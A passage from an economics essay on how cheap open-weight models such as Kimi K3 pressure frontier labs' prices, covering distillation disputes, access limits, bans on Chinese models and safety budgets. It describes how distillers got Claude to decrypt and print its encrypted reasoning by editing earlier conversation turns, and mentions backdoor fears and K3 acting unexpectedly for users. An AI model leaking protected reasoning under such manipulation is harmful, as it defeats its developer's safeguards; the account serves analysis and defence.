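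The calculation extrapolates from a sample of about 1% of the market and assumes that prices stay fixed. If most customers had switched to open models, hosts would have needed many more chips, and the closed labs would probably have cut their prices to keep some customers. Nagle and Yue also point out that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer and cheaper closed model, so not all of the estimated savings depend on open weights.

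Some of the $24.8 billion in forgone savings pays for things that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or a vendor that can be held liable, and some is spent by customers who don't know that a better offer exists. Nagle and Yue could not separate the two.

If open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, total spending would rise by only 1 to 3.5%, or roughly $0.35 billion to $1.2 billion a year, by one estimate. Open models therefore saved their own users fairly little in 2025. The estimate omits any savings to customers of closed models from competition that kept closed prices down, and those could be much larger.

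### What buyers get besides the weights

Moonshot was short of computing capacity when it paused new subscriptions, which Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) dates to 19 July. The company said in a statement, reported in TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026), that requests in the 48 hours after K3's launch had brought its computers close to their limit. K3 was also slow. Taboga reports that it wrote about 33 tokens per second, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

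This advantage of the US labs can shrink fairly quickly, because other companies can add capacity once they have the weights. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and some open models had more than 20 hosts. But most open models had only one host in late 2025, and a model as large as K3 needs equipment that few hosts own. The labs' capacity advantage is therefore weakest against popular models of moderate size and strongest against the largest ones, which compete most closely with their best products.

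Tools and integration also make it harder for customers to switch. A company that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has given it permission to change files, connected it to the software that tests new code, and written instructions tailored to Claude. To switch, the company must redo much of this work and check the results. On Azure, just over half of companies used a single model in any given month of mid-2025, and most of those that used several still used one of them for more than 90% of their work. This evidence is limited because OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models there at the time.

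Customers also tend to upgrade within a family of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues compared only the weeks before and after each release, so other events could have affected the result, but they saw the same pattern with Claude 4 Sonnet.

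Switching costs of this kind deter buyers only until the saving is large enough to cover the move. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. A company that already buys through a service like OpenRouter can try another model by changing a setting, though it still has to test the results. The tools may also become available to everyone. In July 2026 SpaceXAI published the software behind its coding agent, according to Axios.

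Contracts and legal trust are harder for a cheap rival to match. A bank or hospital needs a supplier that will document how it handles data, keep the data in a particular country, submit to audits and accept liability. A downloaded file of weights comes with none of this, but a company that hosts the model can provide it. Azure already sold DeepSeek's models in 2025, with the customer's contract being with Microsoft. Nagle and Yue say that organisations they spoke to often missed this distinction between developer and host, and worried that a foreign developer could intercept their queries even when the model ran on local machines.

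A contract with a US host does not resolve doubts about the model itself. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when its instructions are ambiguous, and changing who owns the servers does not fix this. I expect closed models' advantage in trust to erode more slowly than their other advantages, because it depends on lawyers and regulators as well as engineers.

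The labs also have years of records of what users asked for and how they corrected the answers. A rival can try to recover some of the benefit by distillation. Taboga argues that this may work badly for long tasks because a model trained to copy another has seen only the situations the original reached. If it has a 1% chance of straying at each step, the chance that it strays at least once is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and it has not learned how to recover. This would protect the labs most in agent work, where they earn premium prices. However, a rival can also run its own reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success with that method suggests that the labs' records protect them less than Taboga's argument implies.

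### How investors read the releases

Share prices are also evidence of who has pricing power, because investors lose money if they misjudge it. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compares the market reactions to K3 and R1. The overall falls were almost the same, with the S&P 500 index of large US companies down 1.5% both times, but the losses fell on different firms, according to Taboga's figures.

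| | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

Taboga thinks R1 changed investors' view of how many chips AI would need because DeepSeek seemed to have trained a strong model very cheaply. K3 was expensive, so it gave them no similar reason to change their view. It added another supplier near the frontier, which fits the heavy losses of Zhipu and MiniMax.

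Companies were also reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate the effect of either release from these other events. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed on a stock exchange. Futures tied to their expected share prices fell 5.0% and 1.8% after K3, but these trade on cryptocurrency exchanges with few buyers and sellers. The fall in Alphabet's shares is a poor substitute for a fall in theirs, because most of Alphabet's profit comes from other businesses.

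Investors' fear that cheap models would reduce demand for chips proved wrong, at least over the following year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use. That is compatible with the low short-run elasticity in Demirer and colleagues' data, since companies may take a year or more to find new uses for cheap tokens. But models also improved a great deal over that year, and demand would have grown even at constant prices.

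*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. It tracked the yield on long-term US government bonds, which is the annual return that lenders require, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one.

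In economic theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect faster growth, because they have less reason to save. On that reading, investors saw open releases as better news for growth than closed ones. Björkegren also suggests investors may have expected the gains to go to different people, or expected companies to borrow more to build their own systems around open models. The difference between open and closed releases did not depend on whether an open model was Chinese or how close it was to the frontier.

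This evidence is thin. The sample has a release about every three weeks, so the six-week windows overlap. Björkegren's main estimates allow for this, but they depend on the timing of releases being unrelated to other news affecting interest rates. In some tests, the rise after open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend. The sample ends before K3 and leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. The results give some reason to think that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but they are little help in judging what a frontier lab can charge.

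### Where the labs can still charge more

Buyers on OpenRouter pay very different amounts for different kinds of work. In late 2025, translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while companies trying to improve their search rankings paid $1.40. Translation customers chose models with an average score of 32 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, and programmers chose models averaging 51. Even so, most customers had decided that the strongest model was not worth its price, since nine-tenths of all tokens came from models scoring about 60 or less when the best available scored above 70.

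When customers buy tokens directly and can switch, the labs have lost most of their pricing power over routine work such as translation, summaries, data extraction and much customer service. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software company Mozilla, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A lab can keep these customers only by offering a small model at a price close to that of the cheaper models, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna.

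Closed labs can still charge more where an open model fails at the task, or where the customer needs a supplier that will accept legal responsibility. High-stakes work doesn't always bring a high price. Legal users on OpenRouter paid only $0.16 per million tokens, although large law firms probably buy elsewhere on quite different terms. The labs are also fairly unlikely to lose subscribers to their own apps for now, because subscribers' history and settings don't move with them and few of them compare token prices.

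Labs compete hardest for programming customers, who care about both quality and price because their work needs strong models and uses enormous numbers of tokens. Programmers on OpenRouter preferred Claude through most of 2025, until xAI offered a fast coding model at low or no cost and took a large share of the traffic within a week. Claude's usage kept growing at about the same rate, so xAI seems to have mostly attracted new work rather than taking Anthropic's. Whether Anthropic can hold its prices now depends on how often a better model saves a programmer enough time to justify the higher price, and K3.1 Pro has made that harder to show.

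## Responses other than price cuts: open releases, access limits and bans

A frontier lab can respond to a cheap rival without changing its prices. It can release an open-weight model or limit who may use its best model, and it can also support rules that make the rival's models harder to buy. Economists call this last tactic raising rivals' costs. All of these responses affect prices indirectly by changing the alternatives customers have when they bargain.

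In the earlier bargaining example, a customer with no alternative paid $30 for a unit of work, and 50 cents less for every dollar an alternative was worth to it. A Chinese open model worth $20 therefore cut the price to $20. If the government bans that model and the customer has no other alternative, the price returns to $30. If a US company has published a weaker open model worth $14 to the customer, the price rises only to $23. A ban therefore costs buyers less when the remaining open models are better.

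### Open-weight models from US companies

Taboga treats several US open-weight families as a response to DeepSeek R1. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of reasoning models that can run on consumer hardware. Google's Gemma models are lightweight models related to its closed ones, and some can run on phones. Nvidia aims its Nemotron models at companies that build AI agents, and has published the training data for some of the models.

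The timing of OpenAI's release best fits the view that US labs published open-weight models in response to Chinese competition. OpenAI had published no open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Eleven days after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company needed a different open-source strategy, and it released gpt-oss about six months later. Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, almost a year before R1. Meta had made open-weight models popular with Llama in 2023, so Google also faced competition from a US rival.

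Nvidia would have a reason to publish models even without Chinese competition. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that when more companies build on open models, Nvidia sells more chips. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a US start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3.

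Chinese models have also helped US companies build competing ones. The US start-up Thinking Machines released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026, a day before Moonshot announced K3. According to Fortune (2026), the company used an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to generate data for part of Inkling's training. Cursor, which makes coding software, used Kimi to help build its own model, Composer 2.

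An open release by a frontier lab is a limited concession, because the lab chooses how good the free model is. Scientific American points out that OpenAI and Google keep their most capable systems closed. Like drug companies' authorised generics, their open models give price-sensitive customers a cheap option while the labs keep charging for their best products. Nvidia and Reflection don't have a premium closed model to protect, so their releases are more likely to hold down the frontier labs' prices.

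US open models have so far been weaker than the best Chinese ones. In early December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But US open models give some buyers a new option. For example, a government agency that can't use a Chinese model can credibly threaten to move routine work to Nemotron or Beam.

### Accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

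In a memo to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of US labs and of disguising its access through third parties, according to TechInformed. A day later, Google reported that it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It says it linked accounts to Moonshot by matching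 request data to senior employees' public profiles. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Harvesting on this scale is cheap. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total of 6.8 billion tokens would cost $170,000 at $25 per million, Anthropic's usual price for output from its Opus models. Many of the exchanges involved coding and multi-step tasks, so the real average may have been much higher, but even ten times that cost is small compared with the $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May 2026.

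In April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of exploiting US models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun as well as the three labs Anthropic had already accused (Paganini, 2026, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*). That month Anthropic reported further distillation campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese labs, including one by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*).

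In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and the threatened sanctions a double standard. It cited the short interval between US and Chinese releases as evidence against copying, and said many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 partly supports the last claim. However, Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids rivals from training on Claude's answers. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude's answers were used to train K3.

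Anthropic's logs are strong evidence that someone collected Claude's answers in bulk, but they don't show how much those answers improved the resulting models. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks distillation explains at most a small part of K3's quality. Moonshot credits new architecture and better training methods for a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2, and a rival can't work out a model's architecture from its answers.

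The timing also weakens Kratsios' claim that Moonshot copied Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but a government order took it off the market from 12 June to 1 July, so ordinary customers could use it for less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but most of K3's ability must come from earlier work, which may have included distilling older Claude models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

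### Limits on access

Anthropic responded in February by checking more carefully who was opening accounts meant for students, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had often exploited. It later changed how developers can use its models, after distillers found a way to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic sends developers an encrypted record of this reasoning, which their software returns with the next request so that Claude can carry on. Distillers could get Claude to decrypt and print the record by editing earlier parts of the conversation.

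Anthropic now rejects a request if the developer has changed any part of the conversation that came before Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this rule applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Legitimate developers also edit conversations, most often to shorten long ones, and many must now rewrite their software. They can have the reasoning removed instead, but then Claude may use far more tokens. On Fable 5.2 and several other models, only the account that created a reasoning record, or a linked account, can use it.

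Zhou reports that Anthropic also limits or bans suspicious accounts and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. Its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. For the same spending, each useful token would cost distillers 10 to 100 times as much. They could still turn to other labs' models, so Anthropic has asked those labs to adopt similar defences.

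These limits could reduce the pressure that cheap rivals put on frontier prices. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, their models should fall further behind over the next several releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor test, because Moonshot announced it on 23 October, 11 days after Anthropic described the results of its defences, and must have done most of the training earlier. If Chinese models are still about three months behind in mid-2027, that would suggest distillation matters less than the US labs claim, unless Chinese labs have found another source of data.

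The limits also make Claude a slightly worse product for honest customers. The theoretical work of Xu and colleagues described earlier suggests that a developer facing entry may become less open in order to make switching harder. Anthropic gives a different reason for the limits, and encryption already stopped customers from passing Claude's reasoning to another company's model. But the new rules give developers more reason to build their software around Anthropic's tools for managing conversations.

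### The push to restrict Chinese models

In 2025, US officials considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which restricts how US companies can deal with listed foreign firms without a licence. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of them had left by the time K3 appeared.

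In July 2026, K3 revived the idea of restricting Chinese AI developers. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with those developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that stole technology through distillation.

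The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had proposed a ban on open models. Brockman denied taking part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a reply published by the company that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

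On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter asking the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and that the letter did not mention China. OpenAI and Google signed later. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic was not on the list.

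The signatories argue that open models lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and let more people find and fix security flaws. They accept that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. They also want the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted measures and to leave ordinary distillation alone.

Many of them would also lose money from a ban. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to the companies that host open models, Fireworks AI is one such host, and DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the fight was mostly about money and market power, with security an afterthought.

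The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making US models more competitive. By mid-October it had put no Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. Sacks suggested that the labs' own defences had made government action less urgent. Congress has focused on the government's own purchases, as Australia and Czechia did in 2025.

| Measure | Whom it would affect | Latest known status |
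|---|---|---|
| Australian ban on DeepSeek products | Federal government systems | Adopted February 2025 |
| Czech restriction on DeepSeek products | State administration | Adopted July 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | US federal agencies | Introduced June 2025; not passed by August 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | US federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | US Department of Defense; names ten Chinese developers and covers models derived from theirs | Proposed as of mid-October 2026 |
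| Rule on remote use of US chips | Foreign data centres serving Chinese customers | In force since 16 November 2026 |

The China FIREWALL Act could also affect private buyers, because agencies could no longer buy software that relies on a restricted model. Suppose a software company saves $2 million a year by using Kimi and earns $3 million a year in profit from government contracts. It would have to drop Kimi, keep two versions of its product or give up the contracts. If keeping two versions costs too much, the company would drop Kimi for all its customers, even if agencies make up only a twentieth of its sales. One of Axios' sources thought pressure through procurement rules and threats would work more slowly than a ban but last longer.

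### Security and protectionism

The security argument is strongest for government systems. Officials worry that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an attacker control it or extract information. Running the model on a US server would not remove the backdoor. A government can reasonably refuse that risk for defence work, and doing so does little harm to competition because agencies are only part of the market.

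The security case for banning private use is weaker. Amodei's two main fears are that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI, and that criminals will use open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He argues that a ban on use by US businesses would address neither, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He says it would mainly "protect US AI companies from competition". That argument deserves weight because Anthropic would be one of the protected companies.

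But Amodei's argument doesn't cover harm to businesses that use a model. A compromised model could harm a well-meaning bank that runs it, along with the bank's customers. Senator Tom Cotton raised a related worry when he wrote to the Commerce Secretary about US companies' growing dependence on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). Rules for sensitive industries, or tests of particular models, would address these risks while restricting competition less than a general ban.

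A general ban would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can store and copy weights that are already public. Large companies would probably comply, but people who meant harm would not. Lambert adds that US defenders would then have only models that restrict security work, while attackers abroad could use unrestricted Chinese ones. This argument depends on how good the Chinese models are at hacking, and in July UK and US government testers found K3 well behind other leading models.

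Amodei prefers stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all highly capable models, open or closed. If the first two work, they will indirectly reduce price pressure on frontier labs by making Chinese models weaker. Anthropic therefore also stands to gain commercially from its preferred policies, even if its security reasons are sincere.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

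Closed US models can also become unavailable. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models (Kerry 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

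A company that had downloaded an open model could have kept working throughout those 19 days. Suppose a company loses $40,000 for each day its AI agents are stopped, or $760,000 over 19 days. If it sees a 10% chance of another such interruption each year, its expected loss is $76,000 a year, which is the most it should pay to keep a tested open model ready. Most customers could have switched to an older Claude model or to one of OpenAI's, so the loss would usually be smaller. Foreign companies have more reason for concern, because a future order might cover every US lab at once. Kerry links the order to other countries' growing wish for AI they control themselves.

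This kind of insurance also improves a customer's bargaining position, because a company that has already tested an open model can more credibly threaten to switch. The June order may therefore have strengthened discipline on US labs, although there are no public figures on how many companies prepared this way.

Publishing a model's weights only partly protects buyers from losing access to it. A company that runs the weights on its own machines can keep them indefinitely, but one that relies on a US cloud host could lose access if the government barred hosts from offering Chinese models. US open models such as Nemotron avoid that risk, so a buyer who mainly wants a model that nobody can withdraw may be safer with a US one, even if it is weaker.

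### Whether Chinese labs will keep publishing weights

The pressure on US prices will weaken if Chinese labs stop publishing their best models. Alibaba kept its largest models closed for years, then changed course in July 2026, within days of Xi Jinping's public support for open-source AI. Lambert reads Xi's speech as a sign that the Chinese government doesn't currently see serious danger in these models, but expects it to act if that changes. Official support could therefore turn into restrictions as models become more capable.

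Stock listings may push labs towards closed models. Taboga cites a report that Moonshot was seeking to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, with annual recurring revenue of about $300 million. Investors who value a lab at 100 times its revenue must expect very rapid growth, which is harder when other companies can sell the same model. But listing does not by itself make a lab close its models. Z.ai and MiniMax were already listed when K3 appeared, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best downloadable model in mid-October.

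A lab could also delay publishing its weights. If Moonshot had held back K3.1 Pro's weights for six months instead of 12 days, other hosts would have received a model about nine months behind the frontier instead of three. Its release would have put much less pressure on the prices of the strongest closed models.

US chip policy affects Chinese labs' open releases in two opposite ways. The November rule described in Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify who is using their chips. It also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. If the rule works, Chinese labs will have fewer chips for training, so their next models may be weaker. They will also have fewer chips for serving customers, which gives them more reason to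 publish weights.

If Chinese labs stopped releasing open models, the ones already released would still hold down the price of routine work. A model that sorts invoices well today will sort them equally well in 2028, and the cost of running it should fall as chips improve. For difficult coding or research, the same models would lose their value as a bargaining tool within months, once newer closed models could do work they could not.

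## Lower profits and spending on safety

Cheap open-weight models reduce frontier labs' profits on tasks that both can do. The labs may respond by spending less on safety work, such as research on making models follow their developers' intentions, tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring for misuse.

### The argument and its terms

Safety work takes researchers and chips that a lab could otherwise use to serve customers or train better models. Labs can afford it because they earn rents, meaning profits above what they need to stay in business. Open-weight models reduce those rents, so labs do less safety work.

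Let *g* be a lab's margin on each unit of work it sells, *Q* the number of units, *F* the money it raises from investors, and *σ* the fraction of all this that it spends on safety. Its safety budget is

*S = σ(gQ + F)*

In the first section's example, an open model cut a lab's margin from $6 to $2 a unit, and the lab had been spending $1 of the $6 on safety. If it sold 100 million units and had no outside funding, its safety budget was $100 million. If it still spends a sixth of its margin on safety, the budget falls to $33 million. To keep the budget at $100 million, the lab must triple its sales, raise $400 million from investors, or spend half of its margin on safety.

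The argument therefore holds only if *Q*, *F* and *σ* don't rise enough to make up for the lower margin. Closed labs' token sales on OpenRouter nearly tripled in the first half of 2026 even as their share of traffic fell sharply, so *Q* has been rising quickly.

### Safety as a selling point

Competition could raise *σ* if customers pay for safety. A Fortune profile of Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes this case under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Businesses want models that don't invent facts and that resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack the model. A lab that can't match an open model's price has good reason to invest in qualities like these.

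But customers mostly pay for protection from harm to themselves. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak the bank's data, though it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon.

Some safety measures also reduce sales. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of these violations were dangerous, but a lab that enforces its rules strictly gives up some of this revenue, and a lab with low profits has more reason to overlook violations.

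### Investors as a source of funds

Frontier labs have spent far more than they earned, so investors have been paying for much of their safety work. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to press reports of its audited accounts collected in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. For a company losing that much money, a fall in *g* matters less than whether investors will put in more.

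*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and said the money would support safety and interpretability research as well as computing power and products. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic did not say how much each purpose would get.

Investors also care about future rents. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article, explains that they valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each partly because they expected the cost of building frontier models to keep rivals out. Chinese labs' progress makes it less likely that this cost will keep rivals out. If investors conclude that frontier AI is a low-margin business, *F* will fall too. Outside funding therefore delays the pressure on safety budgets, perhaps by years, but it can't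 replace profits forever.

### Liability and legal duties

A lab that must pay for the harm its models do has a reason to prevent it, whatever its margins. This incentive works well for ordinary accidents but badly for very large ones. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it would not pay more than that to remove the risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. Anthropic also warned that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance.

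Anthropic has a legal duty beyond paying damages. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect most of its board. This structure lets Anthropic keep spending on safety when profits fall, but doesn't oblige it to spend any particular amount. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that when the company addresses investors, it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

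Safety rules can also weaken a lab against rivals that don't have to follow them. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic told investors that tighter regulation in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster.

Even rules that cover a whole market can backfire if they apply to the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a mathematical model in which a lab builds a general AI model, another company adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Suppose that without regulation the lab brings the model to 25 on a safety scale and the adapting company raises it to 50. A regulator then requires the adapting company to reach at least 45. The lab can then skip safety work, because the adapting company must reach 45 anyway. The product ends up at 45, less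 safe than with no rule. Setting suitable standards for both companies avoids this.

### Airlines and banks

The most direct evidence that lower profits make a product less safe comes from airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the operating margins of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their later accident rates. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and near misses, but this pattern held mainly among the smaller carriers.

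The difference between small and large airlines matters for AI. A small airline that is short of money may delay maintenance or hire less experienced crews, whereas a large one can usually borrow through a bad year. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far raised money easily, so they probably resemble the large airlines. A smaller lab that can't raise money easily might behave more like the small ones.

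Airline history also weighs against a simple link between competition and danger. The US government stopped setting fares after 1978, competition became much fiercer, and accident rates kept falling. But regulators inspected airlines throughout, and investigators published the cause of every serious crash. No one keeps a comparable record for AI, so a lab can cut safety work without anyone outside noticing.

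Studies of banks suggest that competition can change a firm's willingness to take risks as well as its budget. The US government insured bank deposits and for decades charged every bank the same rate, so depositors had little reason to care whether their bank was taking risks. The owners' main reason for caution was the future profits they would lose if the bank failed.

Suppose a bank can take a gamble that gives its owners $50 million half the time and bankrupts the bank the other half. If its future profits are worth $80 million, the owners expect to gain $25 million and lose $40 million, so they refuse. If competition cuts those future profits to $30 million, they expect to lose $15 million, so the gamble becomes attractive.

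Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested this idea on large US banking companies. Keeley measured a bank's market power by comparing the market value of its assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more market power kept more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. Keeley concluded that growing competition had reduced the value of US banks and led them to take more risk.

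The same reasoning may apply to frontier labs. If one of its models causes a disaster, a lab that expects its lead to be worthless in a year loses less than a lab that expects high profits for 20 years. Limited liability shields its owners from losses beyond their investment, much as deposit insurance did for banks. The lab would have less reason to prevent a disaster even if it had plenty of cash, so raising money from investors would not solve the problem.

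Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that competition could instead make banks safer. Much of a bank's risk comes from its borrowers, whereas earlier theories assumed that the bank chooses its own level of risk. A bank with few competitors charges high interest, which leaves companies with more debt to repay and more reason to take risks. Competition lowers interest rates, so borrowers behave more cautiously and fewer loans fail. Boyd and De Nicoló also reviewed earlier empirical studies and judged the evidence mixed.

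AI customers also choose how much risk to take. A company that pays less per token can afford to have a second model check the first one's work, or to run more tests before deploying an AI agent. Cheaper tokens could therefore make everyday use safer even if the labs spent less on safety. Cheaper tokens wouldn't reduce risks that arise inside the lab or from people who intend harm.

### Chinese imports and innovation

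Safety work is a kind of research, so it helps to know how companies' research budgets react to cheap foreign competition. Two well-known studies of competition from Chinese manufactured goods reach opposite conclusions.

*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) matches US patents to the companies that owned them and compares industries with different levels of competition from Chinese imports. After adjusting for existing differences in patent growth between industries, it finds that companies more exposed to Chinese imports produced fewer patents. Their sales, employment and research spending also fell.

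*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) studied companies in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. Patents, productivity and computer use rose in the companies that faced the most competition from China. Companies may also innovate for reasons unrelated to China, so the study used the removal of import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization, which affected only some products, and found similar results. Workers also moved towards the more technologically advanced companies.

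Economists have not settled why the studies disagree. One possible explanation is that a company innovates more if it can expect to get ahead of a cheap rival, and cuts back if it can't. Frontier labs are still ahead and growing fast, so the European result may be the better guide to their total research spending.

That would not protect safety research. A lab trying to stay ahead of Kimi would put new money into whatever makes its next model more capable. Its total research budget could grow while *σ* fell. Neither study can show how a company divides its budget between improving its products and making them safer.

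### Tsoy's model of who invests in safety

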